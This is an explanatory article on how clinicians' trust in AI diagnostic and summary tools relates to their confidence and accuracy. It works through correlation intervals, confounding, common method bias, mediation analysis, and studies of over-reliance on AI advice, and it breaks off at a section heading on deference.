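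Physicians also seemed less resistant to the AI's advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Among those who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But in an experiment with student records, Spillner and colleagues found that deciding first increased over-reliance, so the best order may depend on the task.

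### Higher confidence and more accurate confidence

The prediction alone improved the physicians' accuracy the most but did not significantly raise their confidence. The written explanation improved accuracy the least but raised confidence by about 3.5%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by how confident physicians felt would probably pick the one that improved accuracy less in this experiment.

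However, the written explanations may have made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.084 without AI and 0.494 with written explanations. When the AI was wrong, written explanations still improved the match between physicians' confidence and accuracy, while the other kinds of advice made it worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians are wary of language models and therefore think harder about what they read. Among lay people, written explanations weakened the match when the AI was wrong.

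The improvement among physicians is less certain than the two coefficients suggest. The paper's p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from about 97 data points without AI and 26 with written explanations. The physicians made 3,672 diagnoses, so each data point is probably one physician's average. With 26 physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.494 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. The paper gives p = 0.018 for the difference between the two correlations, but samples of these sizes would give about 0.05.

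If each data point is a physician's average, the higher correlation means physicians who were right more often were also more confident. It does not show whether any of them could tell their right diagnoses from their wrong ones, or whether they were too confident overall.

Suppose a physician is right in 70% of her decisions and, on average, 70% sure of them. If her hospital introduces AI summaries and her average confidence rises to 80% while her accuracy stays the same, she has become overconfident. Suppose instead that her average confidence stays at 70%, but she is now 85% sure when she is right and only 35% sure when she is wrong. A survey of average confidence would show no change, but she would have a much better idea of which patients' records to open before prescribing.

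## What does a correlation between trust and confidence show?

Suppose 20 clinicians each read an AI summary of a different patient's record and decide on a treatment. Each then rates, from 1 to 7, their trust in the summary and their confidence in the decision. The two ratings correlate at 0.50, a little below the 0.60 that Martin-Boyle and colleagues found among scientists at NASA.

Trust in the summaries could make clinicians more confident, confidence could make them trust the summaries more, or an easy case could raise both ratings. Some of the correlation may also arise because the same person filled in both scales within a minute. With only 20 clinicians, the true correlation could be far from 0.50.

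### How precise is a correlation from 20 people?

A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the data. Because r cannot exceed 1, chance errors around a high correlation are lopsided, so statisticians first convert r to a scale on which the errors are about symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.549

The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), or 0.243 for 20 people. The 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.243, which runs from 0.074 to 1.025. Converting this back to r gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.77.

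Trust and confidence share about 0.5% of their variance at the lower end of the interval and about 60% at the upper end. If both ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that 67% of clinicians with above-average trust also have above-average confidence. Across the interval, that figure ranges from 52%, close to the 50% expected with no correlation, to 78%.

The result is statistically significant (p = 0.02), which only means that data like these would be rare if the true correlation were zero. With 200 clinicians, the interval would shrink to between 0.39 and 0.60. With 10,000, the hospital would know the correlation to within 0.02, but it still wouldn't know what caused it, because the interval only covers chance variation in who took part.

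### Does trust raise confidence, or confidence raise trust?

Trust could plausibly raise confidence. A physician who believes that a summary lists every allergy has one less reason to doubt her prescription.

The influence could also run the other way, from confidence to trust (reverse causation). A physician who has examined a patient and feels sure that he has pneumonia may trust a summary because it agrees with her. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) quotes an emergency physician whose ideal use of AI was to "reinforce what I already thought" or to suggest a new way of thinking. If clinicians mostly use summaries for reinforcement, those who were surest beforehand may trust the summaries most.

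It can be reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with you. If the physician has good grounds for her diagnosis, a summary that fits it is somewhat more likely to be accurate. It can also be reasonable for her to become more confident in the diagnosis when a second source agrees. But a summary the model wrote from her own notes is not really a second source, since it may only repeat her opinion.

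Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking clinicians how much they trust the tool and how confident they are in their diagnosis before they read the summary, and by including some summaries that contradict their diagnosis. If confidence drives trust, the clinicians who were most confident beforehand should trust a contradicting summary the least. If trust drives confidence, those who trusted the tool most beforehand should become less confident in their diagnosis when the summary contradicts it. Both could happen at once, and trust and confidence would then reinforce each other whenever the summary agrees with the clinician.

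Darla and colleagues' survey can't settle this, because it did not measure clinicians' confidence in their decisions. Of the 22 AI users, 17 said they were confident or moderately confident in AI recommendations, but those answers measure trust in the AI.

### Could something else raise both?

Confounding occurs when a common cause affects both things a researcher is comparing. *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a guide to surveys that measure everything at one time, gives the example of exercise and gum disease. Smoking may affect both, so the two could be related even if exercise did nothing for the gums.

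An easy case could have raised both trust and confidence among the 20 clinicians. If the patient has a textbook pneumonia, the summary is easy to believe and the treatment is easy to choose. A well-written summary could have the same effect. A clinician's disposition could too, because some people are both more willing to trust a machine and more sure of their own decisions.

Suppose that trust and confidence each correlate at 0.6 with how easy the case is, and that nothing else links them. If a case is one standard deviation easier than average, trust and confidence will each be 0.6 standard deviations above average, other things being equal. The correlation between trust and confidence is then the product of the two:

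0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Ease alone would need to correlate at 0.71 with both ratings to produce the whole 0.50, which seems high, but several weaker causes can add up to it. If ease and disposition were unrelated and each correlated at 0.5 with both ratings, together they would produce 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The hospital would then see its correlation even though neither trust nor confidence affected the other.

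If researchers have measured ease, they can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how trust and confidence would correlate among equally easy cases:

(0.50 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22

With 20 people, the 95% interval for this figure runs from about −0.26 to 0.61, so the data would be compatible with either no remaining link or a strong one.

Adjusting for ease can also be a mistake. If a physician rates the difficulty of the case after reading the summary, the case may seem easy because she trusts the summary. Ease would then be part of how trust raises confidence, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether this has happened. It would be safer to have other specialists rate the difficulty of each case, or to ask the physician before she reads the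 summary.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians trust AI less on harder cases. Choudhury and colleagues asked 68 nurses and physicians how hard each case would be to diagnose without AI. For each extra point of difficulty on a 5-point scale, trust in the AI's recommendation was 0.40 points lower on a 7-point scale. But participants answered both questions on the same page, after seeing the recommendation, so a case may have seemed hard because the AI's advice looked strange.

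The evidence for disposition is weaker. In the same experiment, each additional point of general self-confidence was associated with only 0.05 more points of trust (95% interval −0.34 to 0.44). This is slight evidence against the idea that self-confident people trust AI more, although the interval is wide.

Trust also depends on how sick the patient is. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. Of these, 43 (75%) said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, 27 (47%) for a patient who was getting worse, and 25 (44%) for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The same clinicians answered all three questions, so the drop can't be due to differences between respondents. At least 18 trusted AI for the stable patient but not for the one in intensive care. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers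 may not match what clinicians do in practice.

Clinicians are probably also less sure of their decisions about critically ill patients, which would make severity a common cause of trust and confidence. But severity alone would produce only a weak correlation. Suppose half of the patients are stable and half are in intensive care, and that clinicians trust the AI in 75% of the stable cases and 44% of the intensive care cases. Suppose they also feel sure of their decision in 80% of the stable cases and 50% of the intensive care cases. If nothing else links trust and confidence, the correlation is only about 0.10.

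Researchers could remove some of these causes by giving all 20 clinicians the same patient and the same summary, so that neither the patient's condition nor the quality of the summary varied. But the clinicians would still differ in how hard they found the case, since a lung specialist knows more about pneumonia than a surgeon does.

### Two ratings from one person

The way researchers collect trust and confidence ratings can make them correlate, even if no fact about the patient or the tool links them. People's answering habits, moods and wish to be consistent can influence both ratings, just as they make answers to two trust questionnaires agree. Some people may also think that a person who trusts a tool ought to feel confident, and answer accordingly. Researchers call these influences shared-method bias or common method bias.

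*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of this bias from published meta-analyses, mostly of workplace research. It compared correlations in which one person rated both things, such as an employee's job satisfaction and performance, with correlations in which a different person rated each. For pairs of positive qualities, the same-person correlation was 1.65 times as large on average. Measuring both things at the same time rather than at different times made the correlation 1.21 times as large.

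If the first ratio applied to the hospital, its 0.50 would correspond to 0.50 / 1.65, or about 0.30. But the ratios varied a lot, with the middle 60% ranging from 1.09 to 2.18, which would give values from 0.46 down to 0.23.

The ratio may also be a poor guide to trust and confidence, because nobody else can observe how sure a physician feels, whereas a supervisor can observe an employee's performance. Two people's ratings may correlate less partly because the second person knows less, in which case the lower correlation is not the more accurate one. Researchers disagree about how much shared-method bias matters. Podsakoff and colleagues consider it serious and widespread, but they cite others who think its effects are exaggerated or even an "urban legend".

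Another way to estimate the bias is to look at how much of the variance in ratings comes from the method of measurement. This share averaged 24% across seven analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues summarize. If trust and confidence were unrelated, but 24% of the variance in each rating came from exactly the same habits and moods, the ratings would still correlate at 0.24.

A hospital could reduce the bias by measuring trust and confidence in different ways. For example, it could ask about trust on a 7-point scale and about confidence as a percentage, or it could record whether the physician asks a colleague for a second opinion. Asking about trust on another day would also help, but the question would then measure trust in the tool rather than in that day's summary.

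### A survey of radiation oncology staff

Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people who work in radiation oncology, mostly physicians and medical physicists. Respondents' trust in AI correlated with how much time they thought it saved (0.57), how clear its intended use was to them (0.54), and how well they felt they understood it (0.51).

The correlations do not support Sohn and colleagues' conclusion that clinical trust "is built on experiential utility rather than technical comprehension", meaning that people trust AI because it has been useful to them and not because they understand how it works. With 80 people, the 95% intervals for the correlations overlap, at about 0.40 to 0.70 for time savings and 0.33 to 0.66 for understanding. Sohn and colleagues also tested whether the correlations differed and found no significant difference (p > 0.59).

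Even a clear difference would not have shown what leads people to trust AI. People who already trust AI may judge its time savings more generously, or use it for more tasks and so save more time. Respondents also gave all of these ratings in one questionnaire on the same 6-point scales, which may have raised all three correlations.

Another survey result counts slightly against the paper's conclusion. The 68 respondents who used AI reported greater time savings than the 12 who did not, but about the same trust. If saving time with AI created trust, the users should have trusted it more. With only 12 non-users, however, the survey could easily have missed a difference. The non-users were also presumably reporting the time savings they expected, since they were not currently using AI.

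Darla and colleagues asked about causes more directly. In their survey, 79% of the 57 respondents agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust. A hospital can learn from this what clinicians want from a tool, but people are often wrong about what influences them. Respondents who believe that understanding increases trust may also rate their own understanding and trust to match, which would produce a correlation even if the belief were wrong.

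### How noise hides a correlation

Random error lowers the observed correlation between trust and confidence, just as it does for trust and reliance. Statisticians call this attenuation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.40, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, and a single question about confidence has a reliability of 0.60. The researchers would observe about

0.40 × √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.29

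The same formula can be used to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If the hospital's ratings had these reliabilities, its observed correlation of 0.50 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.50 / 0.73, or 0.68. This estimate holds only if all of the measurement error is random. If a shared mood or habit produced part of the 0.50, the correction would enlarge that part too.

Noise and shared-method bias can also cancel out. In the seven analyses, an average of 41% of the variance in ratings came from the quality that researchers wanted to measure. If that were true of both trust and confidence, and the 24% from the method were the same in both, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.41 × 0.40 + 0.24, or about 0.40. The researchers would have no way of knowing that the match was accidental.

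A narrow range of trust among participants also lowers the correlation. Clinicians who distrust AI summaries may not open them and so never fill in the questionnaire. If the true correlation among all clinicians were 0.50 but only those with above-average trust took part, the researchers would find about 0.33.

### Does a link between people hold within one person?

The hospital's correlation compares clinicians with each other. It shows that those who reported more trust tended to be more confident, but not that a given clinician is more confident on days when she trusts the summary more. The correlation across clinicians and the correlation within one clinician over time can have opposite signs.

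*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced, but any one of them makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

Something similar could happen with AI summaries. Suppose three physicians each read summaries of an easy, an average and a hard case. They lean on the summary more when they are unsure, and so give these ratings from 1 to 7:

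| Physician | Easy case | Average case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trust 1, confidence 3 | Trust 2, confidence 2 | Trust 3, confidence 1 |
| B | Trust 3, confidence 5 | Trust 4, confidence 4 | Trust 5, confidence 3 |
| C | Trust 5, confidence 7 | Trust 6, confidence 6 | Trust 7, confidence 5 |

Each physician is less confident when she trusts the summary more, with a correlation of −1. But the physicians' average trust and confidence ratings are 2 and 2, 4 and 4, and 6 and 6, which correlate at 1. A researcher who treated the nine pairs of ratings as if they came from nine people would find a correlation of 0.60.

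It is unclear whether the correlation within a physician would be positive or negative. Choudhury and colleagues' participants trusted AI less on cases they found hard, which would tend to make it positive. However, Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through a case of septic shock, and the clinicians were more open to AI for complex decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, than for routine first steps. Five people are too few to settle the question, and the two studies asked about different decisions.

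Differences between the two kinds of correlation are common in real data, though not universal. In one of the data sets that Fisher and colleagues analysed, 78 people rated their mood four times a day for about a month:

| Pair of ratings | Average correlation between people | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
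| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Across six data sets, the two averages roughly agreed in four of nine comparisons, but individuals always varied a great deal around the average. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure, for example, was below about 0.24 in roughly one person in six. Even if trust and confidence rise together in most physicians, they may not do so in all.

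### Many cases, few physicians

Researchers often collect many ratings from a few people, because physicians are expensive and busy. Suppose the hospital's 20 pairs of ratings had come from four physicians who each read five summaries. The interval of 0.07 to 0.77 would then probably be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 20 pairs were independent, and ratings from the same physician tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where each physician gives the same ratings every time, the researchers have only four independent pairs, and the interval runs from −0.89 to 0.99. For the same reason, the 315 cases in Yan and colleagues' study do not make up for having only three physicians.

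In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, 68 people produced 1,428 trust ratings. The correctness and difficulty of the recommendation, its position in the series and the participants' measured characteristics explained 17.6% of the variance in trust. Once the model also allowed for lasting differences between participants and between cases, it explained 50%. About a third of the variance therefore came from differences between participants or cases that the researchers had not measured. An analysis that treated the 1,428 ratings as if they came from 1,428 different people would badly overstate its precision.

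The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings, but that shows only how people differ from one another. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, give an invented example with ten people and five pairs of measurements each. The correlation between the ten averages is 0.13, but within people it is 0.96. To get the second figure, they fit a separate line to each person's data and give all the lines the same slope. The lines can start at different heights, so it doesn't matter that some people give higher ratings than others.

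The method does not require everyone to have the same slope, but the correlation is lower when a single slope fits people badly. If trust and confidence rise together in half of the physicians and move in opposite directions in the other half, the correlation will be near zero, as it would be if the two were unrelated in everyone. Multilevel models can estimate how much the slope varies from person to person, but they need more data.

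### The same correlation with a good tool and a bad one

None of these calculations include the AI's accuracy. Suppose two clinics use different tools for the same yes-or-no decisions. In both clinics, average trust is 5 out of 7 and trust correlates with confidence at 0.50. When the tool disagrees with the clinicians, they switch to its answer 80% of the time. The only difference is that the tool is right in 9 of 10 disagreements in Clinic A and in 3 of 10 in Clinic B.

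Suppose also that the clinicians can't tell which advice is right. This is not far-fetched, because Jackson and colleagues concluded from their review that clinicians often could not reliably do so. For every 100 disagreements, the results would be:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right before the advice | 10 | 70 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 80 | 80 |
| Switches that were right | 72 | 24 |
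| Own answers kept | 20 | 20 |
| Kept answers that were right | 2 | 14 |
| Clinicians right after the advice | 74 | 38 |

The tool greatly improves decisions in Clinic A and nearly halves the number of right answers in Clinic B, but a researcher with only the questionnaires and the switch rates could not tell the clinics apart. Even relative AI reliance (80%) and relative self-reliance (20%) are the same in both, because the first is calculated only from cases where the AI was right and the second only from cases where it was wrong. The researcher would also need to know how often the AI was right in each clinic.

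Clinicians who trust the tool more also tend to be more confident. If they also follow it more, the most confident clinicians will tend to be the most accurate in Clinic A and the least accurate in Clinic B.

### Experiments that could identify a cause

To find out whether trust affects confidence, researchers can randomly vary trust while keeping the summary the same. For example, all physicians could read the same summary, but a randomly chosen half would first see a short report on how well the tool did in tests. If trust rose by 0.8 points in that half and confidence by 0.2, each point of trust would have added 0.25 points of confidence. Because the report is assigned at random, easy cases and trusting people should be about equally common in both halves, and the physicians' confidence can't have influenced whether they saw it.

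In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind with 420 US physicians. They varied how much information physicians received about an AI tool, whether the decision was a prescription or a referral, and whether the tool advised treatment. They examined how the information and the type of decision affected physicians' confidence and their view of the tool's effectiveness.

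The calculation of 0.25 is valid only if the report affects confidence through trust. A report that mentioned common errors might also prompt physicians to check the record, which could raise or lower their confidence regardless of how much they trust the tool. Researchers should therefore also record what the physicians do, such as which sources they open.

Such experiments also need many people. If the report raised trust by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of trust raised confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, confidence would rise by only 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 700 physicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Zhou and colleagues randomly lowered trust without clearly changing confidence, but with 500 participants they could not have ruled out an effect of this size.

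Researchers can also randomise the accuracy of the summaries. For the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia, half of the physicians could receive a summary that mentions her earlier TIA, and the other half a summary that omits it. If trust and confidence were both higher with the complete summary, summary quality would be one of the common causes of the correlation. If neither changed, the physicians probably hadn't noticed the omission, and differences of this kind could not explain the correlation. Neither result would show whether trust affects confidence.

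Choudhury and colleagues' experiment shows why the random assignment is important. Trust was lower for wrong recommendations, but right and wrong advice came in a fixed order, and each case came with only right or only wrong advice. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to the cases themselves or their order.

In a third design, researchers measure the same physicians repeatedly. If 30 physicians all read the same 20 summaries in random order, researchers can compare each rating with that physician's average and with the average for that summary. This removes the effects of a trusting disposition, a habit of choosing high numbers, and cases that everyone finds easy. It doesn't remove the advantage of a physician who knows a lot about one of the diseases. The best design would probably combine repeated measurement with random variation in the information physicians see. It would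 be better to vary information that applies only to the summary on the screen than to show the test report before some summaries, because physicians would remember the report when rating the others.

### Can mediation analysis find the cause?

Researchers who have randomised one variable often want to know how it produced its effect. Mediation analysis divides that effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that does not.

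Suppose that a hospital randomly gives half of its physicians summaries with citations. Citations raise average confidence by 0.40 points and average trust by 0.50 points. Among physicians who saw the same version, each extra point of trust goes with 0.50 points more confidence. The usual calculation is:

Indirect effect, through trust: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Direct effect: 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15

The hospital could then report that 63% of the effect of citations on confidence passed through trust. But this figure depends on the link between trust and confidence among physicians who saw the same version, which has all the problems of the original correlation. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) points out that randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator. Here, physicians were randomly assigned to see citations or not, but their trust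 in the summary was not randomly assigned. If easy cases produced the whole link, the effect through trust would be zero, and citations would have raised confidence in some other way, perhaps by letting physicians check the facts.

No test on the data can rule out such a common cause if the researchers haven't measured it. They can only estimate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If trust and confidence correlated at 0.40 among physicians who saw the same version, a common cause that correlated at about 0.63 with both could explain the link. Readers can then judge whether a cause that strong is likely.

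Mediation also requires that trust change before confidence does, and researchers can't establish this order if they measure both in one questionnaire at the end. Schuler and colleagues cite a review in which more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

Error in the trust ratings also distorts the result. With a reliability of 0.80, which many researchers consider acceptable, the indirect effect comes out about 20% too small. A true indirect effect of 0.25 would appear as 0.20, and the direct effect would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 because the total stays at 0.40. The hospital would then conclude that only half of the effect passed through trust.

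These limits are more severe when nothing is randomly assigned. Küper and colleagues estimated that experienced dermatologists gave AI advice less weight partly because of lower trust. That estimate relies on differences in years of experience, which researchers cannot assign.

### What is a correlation still good for?

A correlation can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows its cause. If the hospital's 0.50 is about right, a clinician whose trust is one standard deviation above average will typically have confidence half a standard deviation above average. The prediction is rough, because knowing a clinician's trust reduces the typical error in guessing their confidence by only 13%.

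A low correlation can also make a strong overall relationship unlikely in the group surveyed. If a survey of 200 clinicians found a correlation of 0.05, for example, the 95% interval would run from −0.09 to 0.19. Trust might still affect confidence, because opposite effects in different clinicians can cancel out, but the hospital would have little reason to expect confidence to rise and fall with trust.

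Researchers can also use correlations to check their questionnaires. If trust and confidence correlated at 0.95, the clinicians probably did not distinguish between the two questions, and the researchers should reword them before doing anything else.

Finally, a correlation can help researchers decide whether an expensive experiment is worth running and how many people it needs. They should plan for an effect well below 0.50, since common causes and shared-method bias may account for much of the correlation. A hospital that only wants to know which clinicians feel unsure of their decisions can ask them directly and doesn't need the correlation.

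## Why aim for appropriate trust and not the most trust possible?

AI tools make mistakes, so clinicians who follow every answer will follow the wrong ones too. The most trust possible would be the correct goal if a tool were always right. A hospital that buys a tool may still want its clinicians to trust it as much as possible, because a tool that everyone ignores can't help patients. Clinicians who choose which answers to follow will also reject some right ones, and they can end up making more mistakes than if they had followed every answer.

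### An assistant that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a tool that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, gives a language model the most relevant passages, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, and judged whether each citation supported that answer. They could then change their own answer.

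Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. As a group, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The counts suggest that a second look at the question explains little of the improvement, although no group reconsidered its answers without CORA to test this directly. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA had the right answer. In the 44 cases where CORA and the physician were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt, though a wrong answer on the screen may have discouraged them from looking for it.

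When the physician was wrong and CORA right, the physician switched in 64.3% of cases (the RAIR). When the physician was right and CORA wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% (the RSR). Both rates depended heavily on how the physician had judged the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
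| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the answer, participants were much more likely to adopt right advice and much less likely to resist wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A busy reader may still take such a passage as proof.

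The study does not show that the citations caused the difference. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to believe the answer may have judged its sources more generously. The difference in resistance to wrong advice is too large to be chance (the 95% intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%), but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few cases.

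The physicians' judgement of the citations also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others.

Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased lay people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. A hospital that aimed only for the highest trust ratings could apparently raise them by adding irrelevant references.

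### What other policies would have scored

The paper's counts also show how the physicians would have done if they had used CORA differently. Chanda and colleagues do not report the figures for the last three policies below, which are calculated from those counts. CORA and the physician's first answer were both right in 473 cases. Only CORA was right in 171, only the physician in 48, and neither in 44.

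| Policy | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Follow CORA only if a citation seems to support it | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always follow CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always pick the right answer if either has it | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians would have done almost five percentage points better if they had always deferred to the AI, and another six or seven points better if their reliance on it had been perfectly appropriate.

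The physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the 219 cases where only one side was right, they ended up with the right answer 141 times. If they had switched just as often but at random, they would have been right about 119 times. But they kept their own answer in 92 of these cases and were wrong in 61 of them. To do better than always accepting CORA's answer, they would have needed to be right in more than half of the cases where they overruled it.

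The simple citation rule falls short for the same reason. In 75 cases, no citation seemed to support CORA's answer and only one side was right. CORA was still right in 50 of them.

No real group of physicians would reach the 94% ceiling, because they would have to recognize every CORA mistake that they had the knowledge to correct. The case for appropriate reliance over full deference therefore depends on how well clinicians can tell, or could come to tell, CORA's correct outputs from its mistakes. These physicians did not do this well enough, at least if every mistake counts the same.

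### When to follow the AI in a disagreement

Some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree and one of them is right. Let p be the chance that it is the AI, B the benefit of correcting a wrong answer, and H the harm of dropping a right one. If she follows the AI, she gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Following is better on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

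p > H / (H + B)

If H and B are equal, she should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. In Chanda and colleagues' study, p was 171 / 219, or 78%. Following CORA was therefore the better choice unless the harm of dropping a right answer was more than about 3.6 times the benefit of correcting a wrong one.

The value of p was higher when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer (121 / 144, or 84%) than when none did (50 / 75, or 67%). If H is three times B, the threshold is 75%, so the physicians should have followed only the answers that seemed to have support. The table shows how much each policy gains over ignoring CORA, in units of B. These figures are also calculated from the paper's data.

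| Policy | H equal to B | H three times B |
|---|---|---|
| What the physicians did | 110 − 23 = 87 | 110 − 69 = 41 |
| Follow CORA only if a citation seems to support it | 121 − 23 = 98 | 121 − 69 = 52 |
| Always follow CORA | 171 − 48 = 123 | 171 − 144 = 27 |
| Always pick the right answer if either has it | 171 | 171 |

With equal stakes (H = B), full deference to CORA is the best policy the physicians could have carried out. If dropping a right answer is three times as bad (H = 3B), full deference is the worst of the four policies, though still better than ignoring CORA. The physicians' actual decisions do better than full deference once H is more than about 2.4 times B.

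In practice, H and B can differ by far more than a factor of three. Suppose a model attributes a man's chest pain to a strained muscle, while the physician wants a blood test to rule out a heart attack. If she drops the test and the model is right, she saves him a few hours' wait in hospital. If the model is wrong, she misses a heart attack. If missing it is 50 times as bad as the wait, she should follow the model only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. If instead the model suggests the test and she suspects a strained muscle, H and B change places and the threshold is about 2%. She could sensibly reject the model's advice for one patient and accept it for the next, even if the model were equally likely to be right about both.

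The 78% is also only an average. If a physician has just heard from the patient's daughter about a penicillin reaction and the summary lists no allergies, the summary is almost certainly wrong, however accurate the tool usually is.

### When to check a statement in a summary

With a summary, the clinician usually has no answer of her own to compare. Her choice is whether to accept a statement or look it up. A similar rule applies. She should check if

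chance of error × harm of the error > cost of checking

To compare the two sides, she needs to put them in the same unit, such as minutes of her time. Suppose that one in 200 of the tool's statements about allergies is wrong, and that she would spend ten hours to prevent one serious allergic reaction. The expected harm of accepting "no drug allergies" without looking is then 600 minutes / 200, or three minutes. If opening the allergy list takes one minute, she should open it.

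The summary also mentions an operation on the patient's left knee in 2014. Suppose one in 50 such statements is wrong, so this one is four times as likely to be wrong as the one about allergies. But an error about the knee hardly matters tonight. If avoiding one would be worth five minutes, the expected harm is 5 / 50, or a tenth of a minute, and checking is a waste of time.

An error counts as harm only if it would change what somebody does. If she has already decided on an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, a missing penicillin allergy doesn't affect this prescription, though it might affect the next physician's. The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If the notes are so disorganized that she would find it only half the time, the expected benefit of checking is half as large.

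When the summary omits something, there is no statement to look up, so she has to apply the rule to topics instead of sentences. For the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, she could ask how likely it is that the summary left out an earlier stroke or TIA, how much that would matter for apixaban, and how long it would take to search the record for both terms. Omissions seem to be more common than invented facts, so a few of these searches may be more useful than clicking through the citations.

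If the tool improves until only one allergy statement in 2,000 is wrong, the expected harm falls to 0.3 minutes, and a one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. A clinician who checks less as a tool gets better isn't necessarily complacent. But she can't learn the error rate from her own patients, because she might go years without seeing an error that rare. The hospital has to measure the rate by regularly comparing a sample of summaries with the records.

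### Physicians who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when far more of the advice is wrong. The trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which version.

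Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases averaged about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

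Errors in half of the cases are also many more than one would expect from a good tool, but the physicians had no way of knowing they had the worse version. Even someone whose trust matched ChatGPT's usual accuracy would have trusted this version too much. The same could happen in a hospital if an update makes a tool worse or staff start using it for a new group of patients.

A run of good advice may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.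 The most experienced also did worse when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Even here, full deference would not have looked bad, since someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. If the percentages above held across those 40 mammograms, the least experienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%. The radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions and overruled some right ones.

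### The case for deference

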